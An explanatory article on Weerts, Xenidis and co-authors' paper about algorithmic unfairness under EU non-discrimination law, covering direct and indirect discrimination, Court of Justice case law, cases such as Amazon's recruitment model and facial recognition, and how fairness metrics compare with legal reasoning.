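# Mykola Pechenizkiy and co-authors on algorithmic unfairness and EU non-discrimination law

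## The paper's question and the law it applies

Non-discrimination law in the European Union forbids employers, shops, landlords and public bodies to disadvantage people because of traits such as sex or ethnic origin. Many of the decisions it covers, such as whom to invite to a job interview, now involve software that learned its rules from past records. To check such software, computer scientists have devised fairness metrics, which are numerical measures that compare a model's outputs or errors between groups or individuals. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, examine how far the legal and technical ideas overlap. They ask, as a developer would, what value a fairness metric must have for a system to comply with the law. They answer that no such value exists. A lawyer can usually say only that it depends, and much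 of the paper discusses the factors involved.

The subtitle, *Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, refers to a common picture of law as a series of yes-or-no questions, with main rules and exceptions, that ends in a verdict. The authors accept that some statutes can be encoded this way, but they reject the picture for non-discrimination law, where judges weigh the whole context of a case. In an extended abstract under the same title, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) attribute the confusion to both lawyers, who overestimate what technical fixes can do, and computer scientists, who expect legal norms to be more definite than they are. The paper's method is legal and conceptual, with no experiments. The authors examine how EU law would classify three well-known systems (a Dutch benefits-fraud model, Amazon's recruitment tool and commercial facial recognition), then compare the assumptions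 behind fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's highest court.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Raphaële Xenidis, a lawyer at Sciences Po Law School, contributed equally as first authors. Xenidis had already surveyed the legal gaps for the European Commission in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021). The other authors are Fabien Tarissan of the French research centre CNRS, Henrik Palmer Olsen of the University of Copenhagen and, listed last, Mykola Pechenizkiy. He holds the data mining chair at Eindhoven and directs its Center for Safe AI, according to his university page, *Mykola Pechenizkiy*.

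The paper's arguments are joint work, but Pechenizkiy had given his own view two years earlier in an interview for Eindhoven University of Technology, *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). "We should stop blaming the data and make AI trustworthy by design," he said. He said that data are always skewed in some way, and argued that developers should formalise properties such as fairness and build them into a system from the start.

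Researchers in Eindhoven had long worked on technical remedies for discrimination. Eindhoven University of Technology's project page *Fairness-aware AI* dates the pioneering work there, by Toon Calders and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran, to 2008. By 2010 Pechenizkiy and his colleagues were publishing on decision trees, which are machine-learning models that sort cases by successive questions. Their method took discrimination into account both in building the tree and in labelling its end points, and Pechenizkiy said it worked even where a postal code revealed a person's ethnicity. He thus helped develop the early technical remedies and also co-wrote the paper on their legal limits. The two positions are closer than they look, because in the interview he already complained that computer scientists oversimplify problems in order to optimise them, while social scientists often lack a clear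 view of what can be put into practice. He hoped the two groups would develop a common vocabulary.

### Where the rules come from

EU law has two tiers. The upper tier consists of the treaties between the member states and, since 2009, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same rank. The lower tier includes regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which each state must turn into national law. The detailed non-discrimination rules are in directives that set minimum standards, so a state may give people more protection but not less. A claimant can invoke a directive directly only against a public body. In a claim against a private firm, the claimant normally relies on the national law that implements the directive.

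The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU non-discrimination law but does not try discrimination cases. A national court sends it a question about the meaning of EU law, the Court of Justice answers, and the national court then decides the dispute. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's press release *Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017). The Court's interpretations therefore come from a fairly small number of very different disputes, most of them about pensions, dress codes or recruitment rules, and none of the interpretations was written as a compliance specification for developers.

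Sex equality entered European law for commercial reasons. When the founding states signed the Rome Treaty in 1957, only France had equal-pay legislation, and Article 119 required equal pay in every member state so that labour costs would not put French employers at a disadvantage. The article did not specify how to treat pay rules that don't mention sex. The Court of Justice addressed such a rule in 1986, in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*. Bilka, a German department store company, excluded part-time employees from its occupational pension scheme. The Court held that such an exclusion infringes Article 119 if it affects far more women than men, unless the employer can explain it by objectively justified factors unrelated to sex discrimination.

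Weerts and colleagues credit *Bilka-Kaufhaus* with introducing the concept of indirect discrimination, but the term was already in use. The summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *J.P. Jenkins v Kingsgate (Clothing Productions) Ltd* (1981), a case on lower hourly pay for part-timers, lists "indirect discrimination against female employees" among its subjects. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* itself, the German Federal Labour Court had raised the idea before referring the case to the Court of Justice, as the Court's adviser Darmon (1985) noted in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*. The judgment is still the landmark, and the directives still follow its two steps of finding a disproportionate effect and then allowing a chance to justify it.

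The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from 1999, extended protection beyond sex discrimination, and four directives now contain the main rules. The Council of the European Union adopted two of them in 2000. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, the Race Equality Directive, covers racial and ethnic origin across many areas of life. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC*, the Framework Directive, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. In 2004 the Council added *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. In 2006 the European Parliament and the Council recast the older rules on sex equality at work as *Directive 2006/54/EC*.

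Article 21 of the Charter has a longer, open-ended list of grounds, including social origin, property, language and political opinion. But the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The Court of Justice has also applied Article 21 to disputes between private parties.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic, a trait that the law forbids as a ground for unequal treatment in a given area of life. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. To justify the rule or practice, the defendant must show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

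The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kalliri* (2017) is an unusually clear example of how EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. For the academic year 2007/2008, the Greek police school required everyone entering its admission competition to be at least 1.70 metres tall. Marie-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 metres tall, and the police station returned her application. The court found no direct discrimination, because the rule treated men and women identically. It did find indirect discrimination, unless the Greek state could justify the rule, because far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres.

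These concepts correspond to two ideas of equality. Formal equality requires treating like cases alike, and the ban on direct discrimination expresses this by keeping the protected characteristic out of the decision. The Greek rule passes that test, which shows how little the test can detect. Substantive equality takes account of people's unequal starting positions and can forbid applying one rule to everybody. Lawyers usually link the ban on indirect discrimination to this idea. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries. The practice is the same for everyone, but it tends to carry the existing gender pay gap into the new job, so a court could regard it as indirect sex discrimination.

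The distinction also matters because a defendant can justify direct discrimination only under exceptions written into the law, whereas the defence for indirect discrimination is open-ended. If a court classifies a disadvantage as indirect and accepts the justification, the people affected continue to bear it.

### The four elements of a case

Weerts and colleagues derive four elements from the two definitions. The claimant must show treatment "on grounds of" something; that ground must be a protected characteristic in an area the law covers; there must be evidence of less favourable treatment or particular disadvantage; and the defendant must have no valid justification.

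The phrase "on grounds of" separates direct from indirect discrimination. A decision-maker who explicitly bases a decision on sex or ethnic origin discriminates directly. Using a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are linked, can also be direct discrimination. For instance, the Court of Justice treats pregnancy as "inseparably linked" to sex, so refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Looser proxies, such as height, are assessed as possible indirect discrimination.

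Weerts and colleagues warn against equating direct discrimination in EU law with disparate treatment in United States law. Writers on algorithmic fairness often do this, and they also equate indirect discrimination with disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, whereas direct discrimination requires neither intent nor moral wrongdoing and so applies in more cases. This matters for software, which has no motives to examine. If an employer's model marks applicants down because they are women, the employer may be liable for direct discrimination in the EU even if nobody at the firm wanted that result. A developer who learned the subject from American papers could easily miss this.

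EU law protects different characteristics in different areas of life. In employment, the directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The directives therefore apply to an employer's model that screens out older applicants but not to a shop's model that charges older customers more, though national law may go further. Gerards and Xenidis call the lack of protection for the other four characteristics in goods and services a "massive gap", given how widely sellers use algorithms to profile and target customers.

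The directives have other gaps. Directive 2004/113/EC exempts education and the content of media and advertising from its ban on sex discrimination, whereas the Race Equality Directive does apply to education. Neither the Race Equality Directive nor the Framework Directive covers differences of treatment based on nationality. None of the four directives protects people against disadvantage because of their income or socio-economic background, which is one of the main concerns of critics of algorithmic decisions.

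People disadvantaged by a combination of characteristics face another obstacle, which the Court of Justice created in *Parris* (2016). Howard (2024) sets out the facts in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*. David Parris, an academic at Trinity College Dublin, had lived with his male partner for over 30 years. His pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, at 63, and Ireland recognised it only in 2011. A gay man of his age could therefore never have met the condition under Irish law, while a younger gay man or a heterosexual man of the same age could.

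The Court of Justice looked at each ground alone. It found no discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because the age limit also affected heterosexual couples, and it held that a written exception for pension schemes covered the age limit. It then ruled that the two grounds together could not amount to discrimination where neither did so separately. Advocate General Kokott, who had advised the Court in the case, disagreed, arguing that judges would do justice to real life only if they analysed the two factors in combination. Her reasoning seems to fit the facts better, since Parris was harmed because he was both gay and of a certain age.

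The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency has since expressly recognised intersectional discrimination, which it defines as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. Howard argues that the Court of Justice should now revisit *Parris* for the other directives. Until it does, a claimant in a case that isn't about pay has a weak case unless they can prove discrimination on at least one ground alone.

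The third element concerns evidence. A claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case). The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must prove that there was no breach. For direct discrimination, the claimant can point to someone from another group who was treated better, or to a hypothetical comparator if no such person exists. For indirect discrimination, the claimant need only raise a reasonable suspicion that the rule disadvantages a protected group. The shift does not apply in criminal proceedings, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. The shift should help against the operator of a model, who usually holds the evidence, but a claimant must first know enough to raise the presumption.

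Statistics can support a prima facie case, but EU law does not require them. The preambles to Directives 2000/43/EC and 2000/78/EC leave the methods of proof to national rules, which may allow "any means including on the basis of statistical evidence". In *Kalliri* the Court of Justice cited no percentages and relied on the Greek court's finding that a much larger number of women than men are under 1.70 metres tall. The judgment gives developers no figure for how large a gap between groups must be to count as a "particular disadvantage".

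The last step is justification, where the law treats direct and indirect discrimination very differently. Direct discrimination has few written exceptions. A member state may, for example, allow an employer to require a characteristic that is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement" of the job. Age is different because Article 6 of the Framework Directive lets states permit even direct age distinctions that pursue a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy objective, by appropriate and necessary means. This test is close to the general one for indirect discrimination.

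The general test requires a legitimate aim and proportionate means, and *Kalliri* shows how the Court of Justice applies it. The Greek government said that the height rule served the effective work of the police, and the judges accepted this as a legitimate aim. But they doubted that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve it. Some police tasks, such as directing traffic, do not clearly require much physical force. Even if all of them did, strength does not necessarily come with height. Until 2003, Greece had set the minimum for women at 1.65 metres, which Kalliri would have met, and its armed forces and coast guard still accepted women from 1.60 metres. Above all, the police could have tested candidates' physical ability directly, which would have disadvantaged women less.

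That last step is the closest thing to a fixed rule that Weerts and colleagues find in the proportionality case law. If a less discriminatory means achieves the same aim, the defendant must use it. Judges decide the rest case by case, weighing the harm against the aim. The Court of Justice concluded that the height requirement did not appear appropriate or necessary, but left the final assessment to the Greek court.

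## Direct or indirect discrimination: three systems tested

The Greek police had a written height rule, so Kalliri knew why they had rejected her and judges could ask whether height was a sensible measure. Someone challenging a model that learned its rules from data may not know the rule or the reason for the decision. Weerts and colleagues apply the legal concepts to three such systems, beginning with one that openly used a sensitive trait.

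### A benefits model that used nationality

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over false fraud allegations against parents who claimed childcare benefits. For years the Tax and Customs Administration had scored applications with a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor. Applicants who were not Dutch citizens could receive a higher score, which made an official more likely to check their application by hand.

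This looks like direct discrimination because the model took nationality itself as an input, but none of the four directives protects nationality. The Dutch data protection authority relied instead on Article 21 of the Charter, which has an open list of protected grounds. Weerts and colleagues explain that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can supply the link to EU law that the Charter requires, because an authority that scores applicants is processing personal data. The data protection authority concluded that using nationality was discriminatory and therefore breached the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair.

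It reached this conclusion by reasoning about indirect discrimination. Nationality alone does not determine whether somebody is entitled to childcare benefit, because registration in a Dutch municipality or lawful residence also matters. The tax administration could therefore have used a factor closer to the legal conditions, namely whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or held a valid residence permit.

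That is an argument about justification, which would hardly have arisen if the authority had treated the case as direct discrimination. The tax administration failed even the more lenient test, so the choice of category did not help it. But that choice could decide the outcome for an operator who can show that no workable alternative exists.

Parents could also have argued that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin, which would make the Race Equality Directive apply. *Jyske Finans* (2017) makes that argument harder to make. In that case, a credit company required an extra identity check from an EU citizen because he was born outside the EU, and the Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. According to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, the Court reasoned that ethnic origin depends on a range of factors and that a country may contain several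 ethnic groups, so country of birth is not inseparably linked to ethnic origin. The slides also report that nobody had shown that the check put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage.

The Court of Justice returned to the issue in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas", disadvantaged neighbourhoods where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of residents for five years. Tenants there can lose their homes, while the law exempts similarly disadvantaged neighbourhoods without such a majority.

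According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the judges kept the rule that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But they added that a criterion can be inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups. The Danish criterion combines a person's country of birth, the parents' birth and nationality, and a list of countries that count as Western.

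Parts of the ruling are relevant to software. The Court accepted that a higher risk of losing a lease can itself be less favourable treatment, and a higher chance of a fraud check is a similar harm. As de Vries and Ganty (2026) point out in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, the Court also confirmed that direct discrimination can affect people outside the targeted group. Every tenant in a transformation area faces the same risk, whatever their origin. By the same reasoning, a model that marks down a postal code because of the ethnic origin of most of its residents could directly discriminate against everyone living there.

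De Vries and Ganty object to the rule that one factor is never enough, because in practice a decision-maker may need only a surname or a nationality to treat someone as foreign. Their objection fits the childcare case well. The Dutch model used citizenship alone, so under the rule a claim of ethnic discrimination against it would be weaker than one against the Danish law, which has a more elaborate definition. It is strange that the cruder criterion would be harder to challenge.

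The Court of Justice left the decision on the Danish law to the national court. Under the judgment, as quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if its adoption "is based on the ethnic origin of the majority" in those areas and residents are treated less favourably as a result. If the national court finds no direct discrimination, it must still consider indirect discrimination. De Vries and Ganty thought that this left a Danish court hardly any room to deny direct discrimination.

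On 23 November 2026 the Danish Supreme Court nevertheless held that the "non-Western" criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. The court also found no evidence that particular ethnic groups were at a disadvantage. The case was a separate dispute, in which a housing association in Helsingør had ended 91 leases to keep an estate from being classed as a "hard ghetto". The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, complained in Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) that the court had read the law but had not listened to his argument about the reality. The Danish High Court that put the questions to the Court of Justice had apparently not ruled on its own cases by early December 2026. For now, developers have little basis for confidence about which proxies count as ethnic,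 because the Court of Justice and the Danish Supreme Court have treated the same phrase differently.

### Amazon's recruitment model and its proxies

In 2017 Amazon was developing a model to select CVs. The model marked applicants down for wording that revealed they were women, such as a mention of a women's chess team or college. Amazon says it never used the model. Weerts and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that Amazon did use it in the EU, where the ban on sex discrimination in employment would clearly apply.

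Sex was not an input, so the question is how closely the penalised words were linked to it. The Court of Justice developed the idea of an inseparable link in *Dekker* (1990), which concerned a refusal to hire a pregnant woman. Such a refusal can only harm women, although it leaves most women unaffected. A penalty for having attended a women's college follows much the same pattern. Birth outside the EU, the criterion in *Jyske Finans*, by contrast affects people of many ethnic origins and is a poor indicator of any one of them. Attending a women's college therefore looks closer to pregnancy than to country of birth. But the Court has never turned this pattern into a test, and Weerts and colleagues consider its case law too inconsistent to predict the result.

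Part of the inconsistency comes from the choice of comparator, as in the Court's cases on employers' neutral dress codes. If a judge compares religious employees with non-religious ones, many religious employees are unaffected, which suggests that any discrimination is indirect. If the judge compares employees whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else, the rule disadvantages only the first group. The Court treated such dress codes as possible indirect discrimination. Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General, called this "false neutrality". The same choice arises with Amazon's model, which deducted points for attending a women's college. Most women never attended one, but in practice everyone who lost points for doing so was a woman.

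Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth have argued that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, although it is commonly assumed to be nearly always indirect. They doubt that attendance at a women's college is an "apparently neutral" criterion. Weerts joined them for *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which sets out a two-step test. A court would first ask whether a feature can stand in for the protected characteristic, and then whether the model uses it that way. The second step is needed because a CV can reveal an applicant's sex in many places without any of them affecting the score.

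The proposal makes the question easier to investigate, but judges would still have to decide how close a link must be. Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, describes an underlying mismatch, in that the law is concerned with a causal link between a protected characteristic and a decision, while machine learning works with correlations. A model may combine many weak signals, none of which a judge would consider inseparable from sex on its own.

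The category determines how Amazon could defend the penalty. If it were direct discrimination, Amazon could rely only on the exceptions written into the law, and being a man is hardly a genuine requirement for a software job. If it were indirect, an applicant would have to show that the model put women at a particular disadvantage, and Amazon could then try to justify the penalty.

### How large a disadvantage, and compared with what

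The Court of Justice has sometimes looked at figures, but it has not set a numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case, workers needed two years' employment before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. Among men, 77.4% met the condition, compared with 68.9% of women. The Court did not think, at first sight, that the women's share was considerably smaller.

The gap was 8.5 percentage points, and women met the condition at 0.89 times the rate of men. The disparity looks larger when measured by exclusion, because the rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, making women about 38% more likely to fail the condition. The legal definition does not specify which of these numbers a developer should calculate. Treating 0.89 as a limit would also be unsafe, because the Court was assessing one employment rule in its own context and does not use statistics consistently.

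Weerts and colleagues find a principle behind these assessments in *YS v NK*, a case about an austerity measure that cut certain large pensions. The claimant argued that the cuts fell mainly on older men. Advocate General Kokott, the adviser who had urged a combined analysis in *Parris*, was not persuaded. She reasoned that any predominant effect on men would arise because men still earned more on average and held more management posts. She also thought that the measure needed less justification because it did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes. Weerts and colleagues conclude that indirect discrimination should cover the unjustified reinforcement of inequality, not every imbalance.

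This reasoning favours the female applicants in the Amazon case. The company had mostly hired men for technical roles, and the model would have helped to preserve that imbalance. An equally large gap that disadvantaged male applicants might carry less weight. The reasoning is a useful guide to what a court may care about, but it comes from one Advocate General, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court does not always follow a substantive view of equality.

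### Accuracy as a justification

Amazon's most obvious defence would be that the model worked. Selecting good employees is a legitimate aim, and a high score on a test set of past cases held back from training looks like evidence that the model is an appropriate means. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth warn that a court may accept such a score. Another author whom Weerts and colleagues quote expects indirect discrimination by machine learning to pass the proportionality test "in most scenarios".

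The test set comes from the same records as the training data, so if those records suffer from measurement bias, the accuracy score can be worthless. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past recruiters hired all 50 qualified men but only 25 of the qualified women. If the records treat "hired" as the right answer, a model that copies the recruiters scores 100%. A model that finds every qualified applicant is fairer and more useful, but it scores only 87.5% because selecting the other 25 qualified women counts as a mistake.

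A model's accuracy can also fall once an employer starts using it, because the new applicants differ from the old ones or the job has changed. An applicant will struggle to raise any of this in court without knowing how the employer collected the data and trained the model.

The second possible reason Weerts and colleagues give for the unequal hiring rates is that the records were right about who was suitable, but fewer women were suitable because people had long discouraged them from technical careers. Accuracy would then mean more, and a claimant would have to argue from substantive equality, as Kokott did. Even so, penalizing applicants for attending a women's college would be hard to defend, because the employer could test their skills directly, just as the Greek police could have tested strength without using height.

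### Facial recognition and unequal accuracy

The third example is about differences in accuracy between groups, whereas Amazon's model was not necessarily less accurate for women. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, according to the figures Xenidis cites. Their error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for female faces than for male ones, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. The main cause was that the data sets contained too few darker-skinned women.

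Neither race nor sex was an input, so a court might well treat the difference as indirect discrimination and allow a justification. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth again question this, since it is hard to maintain that a failure caused by how a system handles darker faces doesn't depend on race. A darker-skinned woman would face a further problem after *Parris*, because she would have to prove discrimination on grounds of race or sex separately, and each comparison would average the error rate for darker-skinned women with the lower rates for other people.

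EU law applies most clearly where a face check controls access to something else, such as a bank account. If the system rejects darker-skinned customers more often, it denies them a service. It is less certain that a product that only works worse for one group also denies access.

Weerts and colleagues argue that poor performance could restrict access to a service even if nobody is formally shut out. They draw an analogy with *Maniero*, a case about scholarships, in which the Court held that the ban on discrimination in education must also cover access to education. The Advocate General in that case took a broad view of access, which included the ability to buy books and pay for living expenses. Weerts and colleagues raise the same question about cars that manufacturers crash-test only with male dummies, which leaves women at greater risk of injury.

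The argument is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond the case, because a student either receives a scholarship or does not, whereas a face check may work on the third attempt. Weerts and colleagues concede that there is little case law here and that a court would still have to decide how large a difference in error rates amounts to discrimination.

### The exam software case

Robin Pocornie, a Dutch master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, soon tested part of this. During the pandemic, she had trouble logging in to online exams because the monitoring software Proctorio did not recognise her face. She suspected that her dark skin was the reason and took the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, whose opinions are not legally binding.

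Weerts and colleagues cite an interim ruling from December 2022, in which the institute found a prima facie case of indirect race discrimination. The institute based this on her experience and on research showing that face recognition performs worse on darker skin. The university then had to prove that it had not discriminated.

The university succeeded on the main point. In its final ruling of 17 October 2023, the institute accepted that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. It did not blame the university for failing to have the software checked for discrimination beforehand, since staff had been under pressure and had relied on information from Proctorio. But it attributed the university's seven-month delay in dealing with her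 complaint to racial discrimination. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam describes this more mildly, as a failure to handle the complaint "with sufficient care".

In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticised the institute for looking at Pocornie's case in isolation and not at how the software worked in general. The university had submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, and Bits of Freedom had argued in a written analysis that the report did not prove the software was free of discrimination. Bits of Freedom was not neutral either, since it had written its analysis for the organisation that was helping Pocornie.

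The critics still have a point. Indirect discrimination concerns a practice's effect on a group, and an explanation of one student's failed logins doesn't show how the software treated other dark-skinned students. The institute's finding therefore clears the university in Pocornie's case without clearing Proctorio. General research was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, but the university could then meet that burden with evidence about Pocornie's own connection and glasses.

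### Facebook's job adverts and the missing evidence

The same institute reached a different result in February 2025, in a case that started from evidence about groups. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men saw 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, while women saw 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, brought the complaint, and Facebook's owner, Meta, could not rebut the presumption of discrimination. CNN's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

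Meta had acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on users' gender, yet the institute found indirect discrimination, because the foundation had framed its question that way. The Dutch data protection authority had made a similar choice about nationality. Both operators lost anyway, so nobody had to decide whether the discrimination was direct, but that would have to be decided if an operator had a better justification.

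The foundation also had an unusual advantage, because anybody can buy adverts and see where they go. Someone who is refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses more women than men. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives this example in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* and adds that the bank itself may not know. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents who asked for their files received pages of redacted text. The Court of Justice allows a lack of transparency to count towards a prima facie case, but that only helps people who already suspect discrimination. Claimants can hardly count on the operator to raise the suspicion, though this sometimes happens, as when the dating app Breeze did so about its own algorithm in 2023.

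Better access to data would not remove the uncertainty about thresholds and proxies. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the ban on indirect discrimination gives no clear-cut rule, and he favours additional rules for particular sectors. Xenidis would start from the existing law and have judges interpret protected characteristics through the social disadvantage attached to them, not as fixed identities. That interpretation would probably bring more proxies within the law, but judges would still have to decide case by case which ones it covers.

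## What fairness metrics make equal, and what the Court asks

Weerts and colleagues argue that a developer cannot avoid these case-by-case judgments by choosing a fairness metric and making sure that the system meets it. They start from a problem with the idea of equality. The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so somebody must first decide which differences matter, and the principle provides no way to do so. Once there is a standard for deciding, Westen argued, the principle adds nothing, and lawyers should stop using the language of equality.

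Weerts and colleagues need only the first half of this argument. They keep the idea of equality but insist that anyone who appeals to it must answer the question "equal to what?" Every fairness metric requires something to be equal, so whoever chooses a metric has already answered it, often without saying so. The Court of Justice answers it too, but case by case and often without stating its standard. A metric may therefore match the Court's reasoning in one case and not in the next, so no single metric or threshold can represent compliance with the law.

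### What each metric takes for granted

Suppose an employer uses a model to select applicants for interview. In the formulas below, P(selected | woman) is the share of women the model selects.

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

The formula does not include qualifications. An employer who adopts it assumes that recorded differences in qualification should not decide who gets an interview, either because the records are unreliable or because the differences result from past injustice. Pechenizkiy worked on this metric early. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, cites a 2009 paper on it that Pechenizkiy wrote with Calders and Kamiran.

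Equalised odds compares only people with the same recorded qualification:

P(selected | man, qualified) = P(selected | woman, qualified)

P(selected | man, unqualified) = P(selected | woman, unqualified)

Under equalized odds, the model must reject the same share of qualified people in each group (the false negative rate) and select the same share of unqualified people (the false positive rate). If a larger share of the men are qualified, it may select a larger share of them. An employer who uses this metric to distribute interviews accepts the status quo, including whatever made the groups differ.

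Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates among people who share some characteristic R, such as years of experience:

P(selected | man, R) = P(selected | woman, R)

Conditioning on R assumes that R is a legitimate reason for treating people differently. Without a condition, the formula becomes demographic parity. If R is the recorded qualification, it becomes equalised odds. The three metrics differ only in what counts as a legitimate reason for a gap between groups, and a bad choice of R can hide discrimination completely. If Amazon had conditioned on attendance at a women's college, its model's penalty for attending one would not have shown up, because there would have been no men in that group to compare with the women.

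Equal calibration is about what a score means:

P(qualified | score s, man) = P(qualified | score s, woman) = s

Calibration requires, for example, that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 in each group be qualified. Someone who relies on this metric treats fairness as holding accurate beliefs about people. The metric does not determine how many men or women should get an interview.

The other two metrics start from individuals. Individual fairness requires the model to treat similar people similarly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes this as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different applicants x and y are, and D measures how differently the model M treats them. Any assumptions about which applicants are similar are built into d. If d counts years of unbroken employment, a parent who took a career break counts as different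 from a colleague who did not, and the metric allows the model to treat them differently.

Counterfactual fairness requires a person's prediction to stay the same if they had belonged to another group:

Ŷ(A←a)(U) = Ŷ(A←a′)(U)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's group, and U is their other underlying attributes, which stay fixed. To calculate the metric, a developer must first build a causal model of how sex, for example, affects education or work history. The metric assumes that nothing caused by group membership should influence the outcome. The Greek police's height rule would fail the metric because sex affects height, but the Court of Justice gave the Greek state a chance to justify the rule.

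### A hiring example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. One employer selects exactly the qualified applicants. Another selects 45 men and 45 women, taking qualified applicants first.

| | 60 men and 30 women selected | 45 men and 45 women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | men 60%, women 30% | men 45%, women 45% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | men 0%, women 0% | men 25%, women 0% |
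| Unqualified applicants accepted | men 0%, women 0% | men 0%, women 21% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | men 100%, women 100% | men 100%, women 67% |

The first employer meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity, and the second does the reverse, so each can cite a metric on which it scores perfectly.

Real models make mistakes, which creates a further conflict. Suppose that a model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. It selects 52 men, of whom 48 are qualified (92%), and 31 women, of whom 24 are qualified (77%). A selected man is therefore more likely to be qualified than a selected woman, so the model fails the yes-or-no equivalent of calibration. The cause is the difference in base rates. There are more unqualified women than unqualified men, so the model wrongly accepts more women at the same error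 rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no risk score can satisfy calibration and two conditions closely related to equalised odds unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Weerts and colleagues overstate the conflict when they write that no combination of demographic parity, equalised odds and equal calibration is possible if base rates differ. The first employer in the table satisfies two of them. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance also satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, though it is useless for finding qualified people. These exceptions hardly help a developer, whose model will be neither perfect nor random.

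So far the example has assumed that the records of who is qualified are correct. Suppose instead that 60 of the women were qualified and past assessors overlooked half of them. The employer who seemed to choose perfectly now rejects 50% of qualified women and no qualified men. Equalised odds still appears to be met, because the employer calculates it from the faulty records.

Selecting 45 from each group now looks much better. If the 15 extra women all come from the 30 whom the assessors overlooked, the employer rejects 25% of qualified applicants in both groups and accepts nobody who is unqualified. But the records do not show which women were overlooked. An employer who picked 15 at random from the 70 women recorded as unqualified would select only about six who were qualified.

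Weerts points out in her 2026 report that a data set cannot show whether a gap comes from measurement bias or from real inequality without outside knowledge of how people produced the records. Her example is a widely used American system that allocated extra medical care by predicting patients' costs. Patients of colour were on average less well insured and less money was spent on their care, so the system gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Testing the system against recorded costs would therefore have used the wrong measure of need.

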